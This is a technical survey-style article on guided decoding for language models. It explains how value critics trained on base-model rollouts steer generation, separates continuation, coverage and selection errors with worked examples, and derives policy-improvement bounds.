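# Mismatch between the policy a critic was trained on and the policy it steers

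## How a critic steers a model, and what the critic was fitted to

Reinforcement learning is the branch of machine learning that deals with choosing actions to obtain reward. A critic, in this field, is a learned function that estimates how much reward will follow from a given situation. Language models produce text a little at a time, so a critic can score a partial answer and influence what comes next without changing the model's weights. Developers use this method, called guided decoding, to get more correct or less harmful answers.

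The critic usually learns from text that the model wrote without steering. Steering changes what the model writes, so from the first steered word on, the critic scores text that was produced differently from its training data.

### Policies and values

A policy gives the probability of each possible next action in each situation. A robot's action might be an arm movement. A language model's action is a token (a word or part of a word) or a longer block of text, and its situation is the prefix, which is the prompt plus everything generated so far. A rollout is one completed generation and its reward, such as 1 for a correct answer to a math problem and 0 for a wrong one. The base policy, π0, is the unmodified language model. The steered policy, πg, is the process that results when a critic reweights or selects among the base policy's actions.

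The value V of a prefix is the expected final reward if a stated policy writes the rest. The action value Q is the same quantity for a prefix plus one chosen action. Both values depend on the stated policy, and the mismatch problem comes from that dependence. *Finite Markov Decision Processes*, a chapter of Sutton and Barto's textbook on reinforcement learning, gives a small example. A player moves about a five-by-five grid and loses a point for every attempt to step off it. Any move from a certain square, A, earns 10 points and puts the player on a square near the edge. Each further step of delay shrinks a reward by a tenth. For a player who moves at random, A is worth 8.8, less than the 10 points it earns immediately, because the random player tends to lose points at the edge afterwards. A player who never tried to step off the grid would get at least 10 from the same square.

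In text generation, a single function V is enough, as Han, Shenfeld and colleagues (2024) explain in *Value Augmented Sampling for Language Model Alignment and Personalization*. Adding a token to a prefix always yields the same longer prefix, so the Q of a token equals the V of the prefix it produces. But comparing all possible next tokens during generation means running V on every extended prefix, and vocabularies hold tens of thousands of tokens. Han and colleagues therefore score only the most probable few and assign the average of those scores to the rest. Using V alone is less useful for an agent that runs commands on a computer, because the next situation includes the computer's response, which does not exist yet when the agent has to choose.

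### Fitting the critic

Computing V exactly would require averaging over every possible continuation. The textbook alternative, the Monte Carlo method, runs the policy many times and averages the rewards that came after each situation. In text, long prefixes almost never occur twice, so a neural network has to generalize across prefixes.

*FUDGE* (Yang and Klein, 2021) steers a model toward text with a chosen attribute, such as formality or a given meter, using a classifier that predicts from a prefix whether the finished text will have that attribute. To train the classifier, Yang and Klein checked complete texts for the attribute and labeled every prefix of each text with the result, a method that has changed little since. For their poetry experiments, they sampled 10 million training texts from GPT-2 Medium, the same model they then steered.

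Mudgal, Lee and colleagues (2024), in *Controlled Decoding from Language Models*, recast this as the learning of a value function for any numerical reward. Their method dates from 2023, and later work on guided decoding still measures itself against it. Let x be a prompt, y a response that the base model wrote, and r(x, y) its reward. One version of their critic, which they call a prefix scorer, minimizes

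½ Σₜ ( V(x, y₁…yₜ) − r(x, y) )²

where the sum runs over all prefixes of the response. A single reward is a noisy label for a prefix. But suppose that the base model, continuing from some prefix, succeeds seven times in ten. The labels are then 1 in seven cases and 0 in three, and the one number that minimizes the squared error is their mean, 0.7. With enough data and a flexible enough network, the critic converges on the average reward of the base model's own completions. Nothing in the data bears on any other way of continuing.

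*Taming Imperfect Process Verifiers* (Rohatgi, Shetty and colleagues, 2025) describes regression on rollouts as a popular approach. It points out that this approach leaves errors even with respect to the base model, because the network may be unable to represent the true values, the optimization may not find the best fit, and the sample is finite.

Mudgal and colleagues also fit a second version, which replaces the final reward as the training target with the average of the critic's own predictions for each possible next token, weighted by the base model's probabilities. This version can learn from responses from another source, but it still estimates the value under the base model because the average uses that model's probabilities.

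More recent critics work on much longer texts. In *Value-Guided Search for Efficient Chain-of-Thought Reasoning*, Wang, Zhou and colleagues (2025) collected 14 attempts from DeepSeek models of four sizes at each of about 45,000 math problems. They cut every attempt at four random points and had the smallest model, with 1.5 billion parameters, finish the solution from each point. After filtering, this gave 2.5 million labeled completions. Their critic classifies outcomes as correct, incorrect or unfinished, and its probability of "correct" serves as the value. Taking the beginnings from several models widens the range of prefixes the critic sees in training, but the smallest model wrote every ending, so each score predicts how the solution would turn out if that model took over.

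### Reweighting tokens

Controlled decoding offers two ways to put the critic to work. In tokenwise reweighting, the base probability of each candidate token z after a prefix s is multiplied by an exponential of its score, and the results are rescaled to sum to one:

πg(z | s) ∝ π0(z | s) · exp(λ V(s, z))

The number λ sets the strength of steering. Many papers write it as 1/η, where η is a temperature, so a low η means strong steering. Suppose the base model gives one token a probability of 0.6 and another 0.4, and the critic scores them 0.2 and 0.7. At λ = 0 the probabilities stay the same. At λ = 2 the second token's probability rises to about 0.64. At λ = 10 it reaches 0.99, and the base model's probabilities hardly matter.

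The usual measure of how far steering has moved the model is the Kullback–Leibler divergence, or KL divergence. For one token, it is the sum of πg(z) · log(πg(z)/π0(z)) over all candidates. It is zero only when the two distributions are identical, and infinite if the steered policy gives any probability to a token that had none under the base policy. It is not symmetric, since the log ratio is averaged using the steered policy's probabilities. In the example, it is 0.12 at λ = 2 and 0.86 at λ = 10. The expected token-level divergences add up over a response, so a steady 0.12 per token reaches 12 after a hundred tokens. Mudgal and colleagues treat the divergence as a proxy for damage to the model's other abilities and for over-optimization of the reward. They limit their comparisons to values below 10, beyond which they see significant signs of overfitting.

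The exponential form follows from this measure. At each prefix, controlled decoding chooses the next-token distribution π that maximizes λ times the expected V minus the KL divergence from π0. Write w(z) for π0(z) · exp(λ V(s, z)) and W for the sum of w(z) over all z. The objective then equals log W − KL(π ‖ w/W). Since log W does not depend on π, and the KL term reaches its minimum of zero exactly when π equals w/W, the best choice is w/W, which is the tokenwise rule. Given V, this rule is optimal for choosing one token. Zhou, Wang and colleagues (2025), in *Q♯*, dispute that it also solves the corresponding problem for a whole response.

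FUDGE is the direct precursor of this rule. Yang and Klein multiply the base probability by the classifier's probability, without an exponential. They justify this by Bayes' rule, under which the chance of a token given that the text will have the attribute is proportional to the chance of the token times the chance of the attribute given the token. They tested it by giving the model the first line of the closing couplet from each of Shakespeare's 154 sonnets, to which it had to add a second line that scanned, rhymed and ended a sentence. Unsteered GPT-2 never succeeded, a fine-tuned version succeeded 21% of the time, and FUDGE 44%. The grammaticality score fell from 0.52 to 0.44.

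The training data for that experiment contained essentially no correct couplets. Yang and Klein trained separate predictors for meter, rhyme and sentence ending and combined them only at generation time, so no predictor had to learn from correct couplets. A critic can evidently be useful on text very different from its training data, at least when the task splits into parts as cleanly as this one.

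*Safe Inference-Time Alignment via Lagrangian Reward Augmentation* (2026) still uses this template. It writes token-level guidance as the base model's log-probability plus a weighted score, and notes that methods differ mainly in how they define or approximate the score.

### Selecting blocks

The second way is blockwise best-of-K. The base model writes K candidate blocks of M tokens each, the critic scores the prefix extended by each block, and only the highest-scoring block stays. This repeats until a chosen block ends the response. If a block is as long as the whole response, this becomes ordinary best-of-K, which generates K complete answers and keeps the highest-scoring one. The critic runs once per candidate block instead of once per candidate token. K plays the role of λ, since a larger K lets the result drift further from typical base-model text.

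Mudgal and colleagues found that this cruder rule worked better. With response length as the reward, blockwise selection among 6 candidates gave about the same length and divergence as best-of-K with 50 complete responses. This held only for the critic with the one-step-ahead target. The critic that learned directly from final rewards made much noisier predictions, which the researchers suspect is why it did worse. On a harder reward, for helpful and harmless dialogue, tokenwise control helped little, while blockwise control helped substantially but did not match best-of-K. Among the block lengths they tried, up to 32 tokens, shorter blocks generally gave worse results for the same divergence.

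Wang and colleagues later used larger blocks, with the best results at 4,096 tokens per block. Their search keeps several partial solutions at once and ends with a vote weighted by the critic's scores. Across four math competitions, their 1.5-billion-parameter model reached 45.7% with this search, against 39.7% for a plain majority vote over the same number of generations. Part of the gain comes from the weighted vote, which reached 43.2% on unsteered answers. The same critic also guided models of 7 and 14 billion parameters, though none of its labels came from endings those models wrote. The 7-billion model's score rose from 50.5% to 56.4%, while the 14-billion model's rose only from 59.6% to 61.0%.

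For agents, the natural block is a whole turn. In *On Turn-Level Best-of-N Sampling for Scaling LLM Agents*, Bhandari, Gupta and colleagues (2026) had one model propose four or eight actions at each turn of a task in a computer terminal, and a second, stronger model pick the one to execute. Accuracy rose by 5 to 10%. The second model was an off-the-shelf language model, so they didn't need to train a critic. They note that the earlier guided searches they build on used critics trained on rollouts of the base policy.

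### Who writes the rest

Mudgal and colleagues use V⋆ for the function that their critic approximates, which is the expected reward when the base model continues alone, although a star in reinforcement learning usually marks the best achievable value. Both steering rules, however, apply the critic again at every later token or block. In the numerical example above, the first token might score only 0.2 because the base model usually makes a mistake right after it. If the critic would prevent that mistake, 0.2 underestimates the expected reward under steering.

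Han and colleagues deliberately learn values from the frozen base model, which gives the critic a fixed target. In the standard alternative, the policy and its critic train together, so the critic's target keeps changing and its errors feed back into the policy. They justify the shortcut by assuming that a pretrained model needs only a small modification, in which case the base model's values should remain a fair guide. On summarization, their method roughly matched the best of 128 complete responses with at most a sixth of the computation. The shortcut can therefore work, but stronger steering makes the modification larger, so the assumption becomes less safe.

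Researchers in robotics and medicine faced a closely related problem earlier, called offline reinforcement learning. Prudencio, Maximo and Colombini (2023), in *A Survey on Offline Reinforcement Learning*, define it as learning exclusively from a static dataset of past experience. The data comes from a behavior policy, such as the physicians whose decisions are in a hospital's records, and the learner must find a better policy without trying anything out. In ordinary reinforcement learning, the agent keeps acting, and new experience corrects its mistakes. Levine, Kumar and colleagues (2020), in *Offline Reinforcement Learning*, attribute the difficulty to "what if" questions. A policy that improves on the data must do something the data does not show, so a learned function that was accurate on the old distribution is then applied to a different one. In guided decoding, the base model corresponds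 to the behavior policy, and its rollouts to the dataset. Guided decoding has the advantage that anyone with a language model and an automatic checker can generate more rollouts, including steered ones, whereas a hospital cannot treat the same patients again from the start.

Zhou and colleagues make the same point about language models, that a critic may be accurate on the base model's text with no guarantee that it is accurate on the text produced when it steers. *Improving Math Reasoning through Value-guided Informative Search* (2026) keeps its critic frozen while the policy improves, and lists as a limitation that stale values can rank candidate passages in the wrong order, though it does not measure how often. In control, *Scaling World-Model Reinforcement Learning Through Diffusion Policy Optimization* (2026) describes value functions that learn from a policy without search while a planner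 chooses the actions. It also describes a cycle in which the shift in behavior and the value function's errors make each other worse. Still, critics trained on the base model have improved results in poetry, dialogue and mathematics, and it remains unclear how far such critics can be trusted to steer a policy that differs from the base model.

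## Three different errors: continuation, coverage and selection

A critic's error depends on which true value its score is compared with, and work on guided decoding uses three. The base value of a prefix is the expected reward if the base model writes the rest. The steered value is the expected reward if the critic keeps intervening until the end. The optimal value is the highest expected reward that any policy could achieve from that prefix. A critic can match the base value exactly and still be far from the other two.

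When a search commits to one prefix and returns one completion, the best possible score for a prefix is the expected result under the policy that will complete it, as Hariri, Chen and colleagues (2026) explain in *Test-Time Scaling in Reasoning LLMs*. If the critic keeps steering, this expected result is the steered value. The best score is different when a search collects several completions and picks one at the end, because extending even a promising prefix adds nothing once the collection holds a correct solution that a checker can recognize.

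Chakraborty, Ghosal and colleagues (2024), in *Transfer Q*, measure against the optimal value instead. They argue that the controlled decoding of Mudgal and colleagues loses reward because it uses the base model's Q in place of the optimal Q. Their method estimates values from completions by an already aligned model, and it improved average reward by a factor of up to 1.45 over controlled decoding. The aligned model also proposes the candidate tokens, so this comparison doesn't isolate the benefit of better values. *Towards Cost-Effective Reward Guided Text Generation* (2025) likewise scores a partial text by its best possible completion. That score suits a policy that can reliably find that completion, which a lightly steered model often can't.

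The model that completes the training examples sometimes differs from the one that the critic steers. *SCAN* (2025) points out that a critic trained on labels from these completions estimates only the completing model's chance of success, which can differ a lot from whether the step is correct. *Beyond the First Error* (2025) describes mistakes in both directions. A correct step looks wrong if the completing model fails to finish the solution, and a wrong step looks correct if that model later corrects the mistake. Wang and colleagues' critic has this problem when it guides larger models, because it learned from a small model's completions.

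### Coverage error and continuation error

Write Q̂ for the critic's score of an action, Q0 for the action's true value if the base policy continues, and Qg for its true value if the steered policy continues. Adding and subtracting Q0 splits the critic's error against the steered value into two parts:

Q̂ − Qg = (Q̂ − Q0) + (Q0 − Qg)

The term Q̂ − Q0 is the coverage error. It includes every failure to learn the base values, but it tends to be largest on prefixes that the base model seldom writes, and steering leads toward such prefixes. More base-model rollouts reduce this error only slowly. If the base model reaches a kind of prefix once in 10,000 attempts, a million rollouts contain about a hundred examples of it.

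The part Q0 − Qg is the continuation error. It is a difference between two true values, so it remains even if the critic has learned the base values perfectly, and more base-model data does not reduce it. It also changes with the steering. In *Unleashing Implicit Rewards*, Gao, Chen and colleagues (2026) call the value of a prefix "continuation-policy dependent" for this reason, and they keep updating their critic while the policy trains.

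In text generation, a developer can measure the two parts separately, because it is easy to return to the same prefix. The developer can estimate Q0 by running the base model many times from a prefix and averaging the rewards, and Qg by doing the same with the critic switched on. Published evaluations more often report only the final reward, which mixes the two. For example, *Iterative Value Function Optimization for Guided Decoding* (Liu, Li and colleagues, 2025) says that base-model rollouts are a poor substitute for those of a better policy, and that value functions become inaccurate away from their training distribution. It addresses both problems by collecting new rollouts from the steered policy, so readers can't tell from an improvement in the final reward which error was larger.

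### How an exact critic can choose the wrong action

A small example isolates the continuation error. A policy first chooses between A and B. A always earns 0.6. After B, the policy chooses between b1, which earns 1, and b2, which earns 0. The base model chooses A or B with equal probability, and after B it takes b1 with probability 0.4. Its expected reward is therefore 0.5 × 0.6 + 0.5 × 0.4 = 0.5.

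An exact critic of the base model scores A at 0.6 and B at 0.4. Greedy steering, which always takes the action with the highest score, chooses A and earns 0.6. This is better than the base model, as the policy improvement theorem guarantees for exact values, but the best possible reward is 1.0. The critic also scores b1 at 1 and b2 at 0, so the steered policy would always take b1 if it reached B. The true value of B under steering is therefore 1.0, and the continuation error is 0.4 − 1.0 = −0.6. The coverage error is zero.

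Evaluating the steered policy once more solves the problem. B now scores 1.0, so greedy steering chooses it. But this evaluation has to include some rollouts that start from B. The greedy policy never goes there by itself, so its ordinary output would contain no evidence that B had become the better choice.

With the tokenwise rule, the same critic gives a less obvious result:

| Steering strength λ | Probability of choosing B | True value of B under steering | Expected reward |
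|---|---|---|---|
| 0 (base model) | 0.50 | 0.40 | 0.50 |
| 1 | 0.45 | 0.64 | 0.62 |
| 3 | 0.35 | 0.93 | 0.72 |
| 10 | 0.12 | 1.00 | 0.65 |
| Greedy limit | 0 | 1.00 | 0.60 |

The expected reward rises and then falls as steering gets stronger, even though every score is an exact base value. A moderately steered policy still visits B fairly often and usually chooses correctly there, while a strongly steered policy would choose correctly even more often after B but rarely reaches it. A falling reward at high λ therefore doesn't prove that the critic is inaccurate or that the policy is exploiting the critic's mistakes.

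The example also shows why the optimal value is not always the right target. At λ = 0.5, the steered policy takes b1 only 52% of the time, so A, with a value of 0.6, is the better choice. A critic that scored B at its optimal value of 1.0 would push this weakly steered policy toward B.

Zhou and colleagues give a more extreme case. One branch always earns 0.1. On the other, the base model gets a reward of 1 only 5% of the time and otherwise gets nothing, so its base value is 0.05. As steering by exact base values grows stronger, the steered policy settles on the first branch and misses the reward of 1. In both examples, the critic scores a safe option higher than one where the base model usually makes an avoidable mistake.

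When steering with an exact critic improves the policy, Qg is at least as large as Q0, so the continuation error is zero or negative. A negative error means the critic underrates what the steered policy can achieve. Steering with an inaccurate critic can make the policy worse, and then the base values are too high. The size of the underrating matters less than how much it varies between candidates. If A and B had both been scored 0.6 too low, the critic would still have ranked them correctly. Hariri and colleagues make a similar point about search, where the order of competing prefixes often matters more than the absolute accuracy of their scores.

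### Selection error

Choosing the highest-scoring of several candidates produces a separate error, even when the critic is right on average about each one. Suppose K candidate blocks are equally good, and the critic's scores differ from their true value by independent Gaussian noise with standard deviation σ. The block with the highest score will usually be one whose noise was positive. On average, its score is too high by σ times the expected maximum of K draws from a standard normal distribution. *The Winner's Curse in LLM Self-Improvement Loops* (Hu and Tang, 2026) gives this expected maximum as about 1.03 for K = 4 and 1.77 for K = 16. If every block has a true value of 0.6 and σ is 0.1, the winner scores about 0.70 on average among four candidates and 0.78 among sixteen.

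In the earlier formula, this overrating is part of Q̂ − Q0, but it can occur even on familiar text. It averages to zero over all the candidates but is positive for the ones selected, so a developer who tests the critic on randomly chosen candidates will not find it.

The effect has been known for decades, in decision analysis under the name "optimizer's curse". *Addressing Function Approximation Error in Actor-Critic Methods* (2018) writes it as an inequality for reinforcement learning, where ε is an error in the estimated value of an action:

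E[ max (Q + ε) ] ≥ max Q

Taking the maximum of several estimates thus produces an overestimate even when their errors average to zero. *Deep Reinforcement Learning with Double Q-learning* (2015) shows that this can happen whatever the source of the errors, whether environmental noise, an inflexible network or a changing target. These papers deal with Q-learning, in which a critic learns from its own highest estimate for the next situation, so an overestimate spreads to the values of earlier situations. A critic that learns from the final rewards of base-model rollouts has no maximum in its training target, so its selection error arises only when it is used to choose.

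Real candidates differ in quality, so part of the winner's advantage is genuine. If the candidates' true values have standard deviation s, their scores have standard deviation √(s² + σ²), and Hu and Tang show that only a fraction s² / (s² + σ²) of the winner's lead over the average candidate is real. With K = 4 and s = σ = 0.1, the winner scores about 0.15 above average and is truly about 0.07 better. Doubling s to 0.2 makes four fifths of the lead real. An error that all candidates share, such as when a critic scores every candidate for a problem too high by the same amount, does not affect this comparison.

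Hu and Tang tested the theory on models that rewrote their own instructions. In each round, a model from Alibaba's Qwen family proposed four new versions, and the program kept the best one if it beat the current version on a small test. With 16 questions, the test overstated the gain from changes adopted in the first round by an average of 9.1 percentage points, and the theory predicted 9.0. With 256 questions, the overstatement was 0.1 points and the theory predicted 1.3. The averages agree well, but on single tasks with 16 questions the prediction was off by several points. The experiment selected instructions rather than blocks of text, but the arithmetic of picking the highest noisy score is the same.

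If the noise is equally large for every candidate and independent of quality, the candidate with the highest score is still the best guess, even if its score is inflated. *More Test-Time Compute Can Hurt* (Dalal, Hallak and colleagues, 2026) considers one correct candidate that is better by Δ than each of n − 1 wrong ones. Selection boosts the highest of the wrong scores by roughly σ√(2 ln(n − 1)), while the correct candidate gets no boost. The paper concludes that search may do harm once this boost exceeds Δ. But even then the correct candidate is more likely than any other to have the highest score, so choosing by score still beats choosing at random. The formula also overestimates the boost for small searches. With 15 wrong candidates it gives 2.33σ, while the exact average is about 1.74σ.

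The experiment is more informative than the formula. It used beam search, which keeps and extends several partial solutions at once, with three models of 7 to 8 billion parameters on 5,975 questions from ten subjects. One version scored candidates by perplexity, a measure of how predictable a text is to the model that wrote it. The other used a trained critic called Math-Shepherd. When the search kept four partial solutions, the trained critic raised accuracy by 3.4 to 8.9 points. Perplexity made almost no difference for one model and lowered the others' accuracy by 5.4 and 3.9 points. So whether a wider search helps depends on the quality of the scorer. Equal random noise can't explain the losses, so perplexity probably favors some wrong answers systematically, such as fluent text with a mistake in it.

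Selection does the most damage when the critic is less accurate about some candidates than about others. Suppose one familiar candidate is worth 0.6 and the critic scores it correctly, while sixteen unfamiliar candidates are worth 0.5 each and their scores have a standard deviation of 0.2. The highest unfamiliar score will average 0.85, and picking the highest score overall will select a worse candidate more than 99% of the time. The large errors are due to a lack of coverage, and selection favors the candidates whose scores are too high because of them.

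*Winner's Curse Drives False Promises in Data-Driven Decisions* (2026) gives a theoretical example in which this completely defeats ordinary checks. A straight-line model predicts the outcome of treatments on a scale from 0 to 1, using data that covers the scale evenly. Its average error on that data can be arbitrarily small, since large errors on a narrow part of the scale barely affect the average. The model's recommendation is the treatment at 1, where the predicted benefit is large but the actual benefit is zero. Testing on held-out data doesn't help, because that data has the same even spread and so contains few cases near 1.

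Selection error and continuation error can cancel each other. Suppose that ten candidate blocks each have a value of 0.5 under the base policy and 0.65 under the steered policy, and that the critic estimates the base value with noise of standard deviation 0.1. The highest of the ten scores will average about 0.65, which matches the steered policy's actual reward. The critic would look well calibrated in a comparison of predicted and actual rewards, even though continuation error lowers the winning score by 0.15 and selection error raises it by about the same amount. With only four candidates the winning score would be too low on average, and with sixteen it would be too high. Measured overestimation, the focus of much of the work in offline reinforcement learning, is therefore the net effect of errors that can offset each other.

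### Reward models that expect complete responses

Some guided decoding methods have another fault, which doesn't depend on steering. They score unfinished responses with a reward model that learned to judge complete ones. Such a model usually learns from pairs of responses to the same prompt, one of which people preferred. Training raises the score of the preferred response relative to the other, and it doesn't use any unfinished text.

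*A Critical Look At Tokenwise Reward-Guided Text Generation* (Rashid, Wu and colleagues, 2024) proves that training a reward model only on complete responses can leave its scores for unfinished responses arbitrary. In an extreme example, the reward model scores complete responses correctly but gives every unfinished response a zero. It fits the training data perfectly, yet the steered policy is identical to the base model until the last token. This fault differs from an error caused by steering because a test on the base model's own unfinished text would reveal it.

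Gao and colleagues found a related problem in critics that compute a response's score as a sum over its tokens. If training fixes only the sum, and two tokens should total 2, scores of 5 and −3 fit as well as 1 and 1. Gao and colleagues instead trained the score of every prefix. With a 0.6-billion-parameter model, this raised the result on a test of finding the faulty step in a solution from 25.4 to 39.1. Accuracy at choosing among complete answers rose only from 26.3 to 28.1, as expected if the main weakness was in the scores of unfinished text.

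It is harder to tell how serious the fault is in practice. In *From Outcomes to Processes*, Xie, Xu and colleagues (2025) cut pairs of responses short and checked whether reward models for complete responses scored the opening of the better response higher. The models did so for 57% of pairs after 5 tokens and 60% after 50, where guessing would give 50%. Even a perfect critic could not reach the 100% that Xie and colleagues treat as the ideal, because five tokens seldom show which response will turn out better. GPT-4 and DeepSeek-V3, used as substitutes for human readers, preferred the better response's opening less than 45% of the time after 5 tokens. Low agreement on such short openings is therefore weak evidence against the reward models.

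Rashid and colleagues fix the fault by training on unfinished responses, giving each one the label of the complete response it came from. With unlimited data, the difference between two scores then reflects how likely one beginning is to lead to the preferred response. That likelihood depends on how the people or models that wrote the training responses usually continued. The new scores are therefore again values under a particular policy, and steering by them brings back the continuation error.

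## What one step of improvement guarantees

Steering by an exact critic of the base model never lowers the expected reward below the base model's own, even though the critic's values don't account for later steering. This is the policy improvement theorem. A related equation, the performance difference lemma, gives the size of the improvement. A learned critic has errors, so the guarantee depends on their size, the prefixes where they occur, and the number of decisions in a response.

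### Switching over one decision at a time

The advantage of an action, A0(s, a) = Q0(s, a) − V0(s), measures how much better the action is than the base policy's average choice at the same prefix, if the base policy writes the rest. The base policy's choices have an average advantage of zero at every prefix, because V0 is the average of Q0 over those choices. By the policy improvement theorem, if the steered policy's choices have an average advantage of zero or more at every prefix, its expected reward is at least as high as the base policy's.

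To prove this, take a response with H decisions and let the steered policy make only the first one, after which the base policy takes over. The expected reward changes by the average advantage of that first choice. Now let the steered policy make the first two decisions. The first choice stays as it was, so the only further change is the average advantage of the second choice, at the prefixes to which the first one led. After H such switches the steered policy makes every decision, and the changes add up to

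J(πg) − J(π0) = Σₜ E[ A0(sₜ, aₜ) ]

where J is a policy's expected reward, the sum runs over the H decisions, and sₜ and aₜ are the prefixes and actions that occur when the steered policy writes the response. If no term is negative, the sum can't be negative either, which proves the theorem. The equation is the performance difference lemma. Kakade and Langford (2002), in *Approximately Optimal Approximate Reinforcement Learning*, proved it for rewards that arrive at every step and shrink by a discount factor γ with each step of delay.

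The advantages in this sum are the base policy's, evaluated at the prefixes that the steered policy visits. The steered policy's values do not appear in the sum, so continuation error has no effect on the comparison with the base model. An exact base critic is therefore the right critic for improving on the base model, whichever policy generates the rest of the text. Values under the steered policy are needed only to improve on the steered policy itself.

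If the critic is exact, all the usual steering rules meet the theorem's condition. Greedy steering takes the best action, which can't be worse than the average one. Under the tokenwise rule, the average score at a prefix changes with λ at a rate equal to the variance of the scores, so it never falls as λ increases. In blockwise best-of-K, a whole block counts as one action, and the best of K blocks is on average at least as good as a single block. Each rule is therefore safe at any strength, although more strength is not always better, as the example with options A and B showed.

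The theorem gives no minimum size for the improvement. Agarwal, Jiang and Kakade (2019) prove in *Reinforcement Learning* that one exact greedy step shrinks the largest gap between a policy's action values and the optimal ones to at most γ times its previous size. With γ = 0.9, the gap shrinks by at least 10%. But a task that rewards only the final answer usually has no discount, so γ is 1 and the bound guarantees no reduction.

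### When the critic is nearly right everywhere

Now let the critic make errors, but never larger than ε, on any action at any prefix. Call the truly best action a⁺ and the action with the highest score â. Then

Q0(s, â) ≥ Q̂(s, â) − ε ≥ Q̂(s, a⁺) − ε ≥ Q0(s, a⁺) − 2ε

The first and last steps use the limit on the error, and the middle one holds because â has the highest score. The greedy action is therefore at most 2ε worse than the best one. Since the best action is at least as good as the average, the greedy action's advantage is at least −2ε. By the performance difference lemma, greedy steering over H decisions does at most 2Hε worse than the base model. Agarwal and colleagues use the same argument for discounted rewards, where 1/(1 − γ) replaces H.

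Suppose rewards lie between 0 and 1 and the critic is excellent, with ε = 0.01. If it steers each of 200 tokens, the bound on the loss is 4, which guarantees nothing because the loss can't exceed 1. If it instead chooses among blocks, and the response is four blocks long, the bound is 0.08. With the 4,096-token blocks that worked best for Wang and colleagues, four decisions are enough for a solution of about 16,000 tokens.

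To get the 0.08 guarantee for 200 token decisions, the critic would need an ε of 0.0002. Even direct measurement needs a very large number of rollouts to be that precise. At a prefix where the base model succeeds half the time, averaging 2,500 rollouts gives a standard error of 0.01, while a standard error of 0.0002 takes 6.25 million rollouts.

The bound describes the worst case, in which the critic overrates the chosen action by ε and underrates the best one by ε at every decision. It also omits the gain from steering. In blockwise selection, the chosen block is at most 2ε worse than the best of the K candidates. If the best candidate is better than the base model's average block by 0.05 at each of four decisions, steering with ε = 0.01 gains at least 4 × (0.05 − 0.02) = 0.12.

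Gentler steering also risks less. Let D be the total variation distance between the steered and base policies at a prefix, which is half the sum of the absolute differences in probability. This equals the share of probability that steering moves from some actions to others. Tokenwise steering loses at most 2εD at that prefix, instead of 2ε. In the earlier two-token example, λ = 2 raised the second token's probability from 0.4 to 0.64, so D is 0.24. Over 200 such tokens the possible loss is more than 0.95, which is still close to the largest loss possible. In real text, the base model gives nearly all the probability to one token at many positions, so moderate steering moves little probability there and the bound is smaller.

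### When the critic is right only on average

Training reduces the critic's average error on prefixes that the base model generated, but it doesn't limit the largest error. Agarwal and colleagues explain that this isn't enough, because the performance difference lemma requires accuracy on the prefixes that the steered policy visits. Those prefixes depend on the critic, including its mistakes.

Let e(s) be the critic's largest error on any next action after prefix s, and suppose e(s) averages ε over the base model's prefixes at every stage of the response. The average over steered prefixes is the same average with each prefix weighted by its density ratio, which is its probability under the steered policy divided by its probability under the base policy. If this ratio never exceeds C, the average error on steered prefixes is at most Cε, and the bound on the loss grows from 2Hε to 2CHε.

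In text, C can become very large. The probability of a prefix is the product of its tokens' probabilities, so the density ratio is also a product. If steering makes each token of a 100-token prefix 1.1 times as probable, the ratio for that prefix is 1.1¹⁰⁰, or about 14,000. The average error would have to be 14,000 times smaller to compensate.

Ratios of this size occur in ordinary use. The KL divergence of a whole response is the average logarithm of this ratio, so at a divergence of 10, the limit Mudgal and colleagues set for their comparisons, the typical ratio is around e¹⁰, or 22,000. A robot can often reach the same position by several routes, so the ratio for that position can be much lower than for any one route. A language model can reach a prefix by only one route, because the prefix contains its whole history.

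Larger blocks help less here than under the uniform error limit. Best-of-K can make a block up to K times as probable as it was under the base model, and these ratios multiply across blocks. With two candidates per block, the ratio is at most 1 at the first decision, then 2, 4 and 8. For ε = 0.01, the bound over four decisions is 2 × 0.01 × (1 + 2 + 4 + 8) = 0.30, compared with 0.08 for a critic that is accurate to within 0.01 everywhere. With four candidates per block, the bound is 1.70, which is too large to guarantee anything.

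Such large losses occur only if the critic's errors are concentrated on the prefixes that steering favors most. If errors and density ratios were uncorrelated, the average error would be the same on steered prefixes as on base prefixes, because the density ratio averages 1 over the base model's text. Some correlation is likely because steering favors prefixes that the critic overrates, but its strength has to be measured.

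Kakade and Langford give an example in which the base policy almost never produces useful data. An agent moves along a line with a goal at the right end. Two of its three actions move it left, and one moves it right. If it chooses at random on a line of 50 positions, it needs about 10¹⁵ steps on average to reach the goal. If the reward shrinks with delay, an exact critic would still steer the agent correctly, since each position is worth very slightly more than the one to its left. But a critic that scored every position zero would also have a tiny average error on the random agent's data, even though it would give the agent no direction.

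They remedy this by starting training from a wide spread of situations, including ones that the base policy rarely reaches. They call this a restart distribution and note that it is a strong assumption for an agent that can't return to an earlier state. For a language model it is easy to satisfy, since any text can serve as a prefix, but the difficulty is choosing prefixes like those the steered policy will visit.

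### Judging the new policy on the old policy's text

Another approach avoids the density ratio by evaluating the steered policy's choices on base-model prefixes, where the critic has data, and subtracting a penalty because the steered policy will visit other prefixes. The region around the base policy where this estimate is reliable is called a trust region.

Kakade and Langford proved an early version of this guarantee for a mixed policy, which makes the greedy choice with a small probability α at each decision and follows the old policy otherwise. With α = 0.01, there is a 37% chance of following the old policy for 100 decisions in a row, and in those cases the agent is exactly where the old policy would have taken it. If the greedy choices have a positive average advantage on the old policy's states, a small enough α guarantees an improvement, even if some of those choices are bad.

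Guided decoding doesn't mix policies in this way. Schulman, Levine and colleagues (2015), in *Trust Region Policy Optimization*, extended the guarantee to any new policy by replacing α with the largest total variation distance at any state. Call this distance δ. The same reasoning works for a response with H decisions and a reward between 0 and 1. At each decision, the steered and base policies can make the same choice with a probability of at least 1 − δ, so after t decisions their prefixes differ with a probability of at most tδ. The average advantage of the steered choices is at most δ in size at any prefix, because steering moves only that much probability between actions whose values lie between 0 and 1. Replacing steered prefixes with base prefixes therefore changes the term for decision t by at most 2δ · (t − 1)δ. Summing over all decisions gives

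J(πg) − J(π0) ≥ G − (δH)²

where G is the sum of the steered choices' average advantages on base-model prefixes. A developer can estimate G from base-model text. If the critic's error e(s) averages ε on that text, the estimate of G is off by at most 2Hε, without a factor of 14,000.

This guarantee is still very restrictive. Steering changes at most δH tokens per response on average, and G can't be larger than δH. The penalty is the square of δH, so the guarantee can only be positive if δH is below 1. It never exceeds 0.25, which it reaches when steering changes an average of half a token per response and each change turns a certain failure into a certain success. For a 200-token response, that requires a δ of 0.0025. Steering by blocks has the same problem. Picking the better of two blocks moves a quarter of the probability if no two blocks have equal scores, so δH is 1 over four decisions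 and the guarantee can't be positive.

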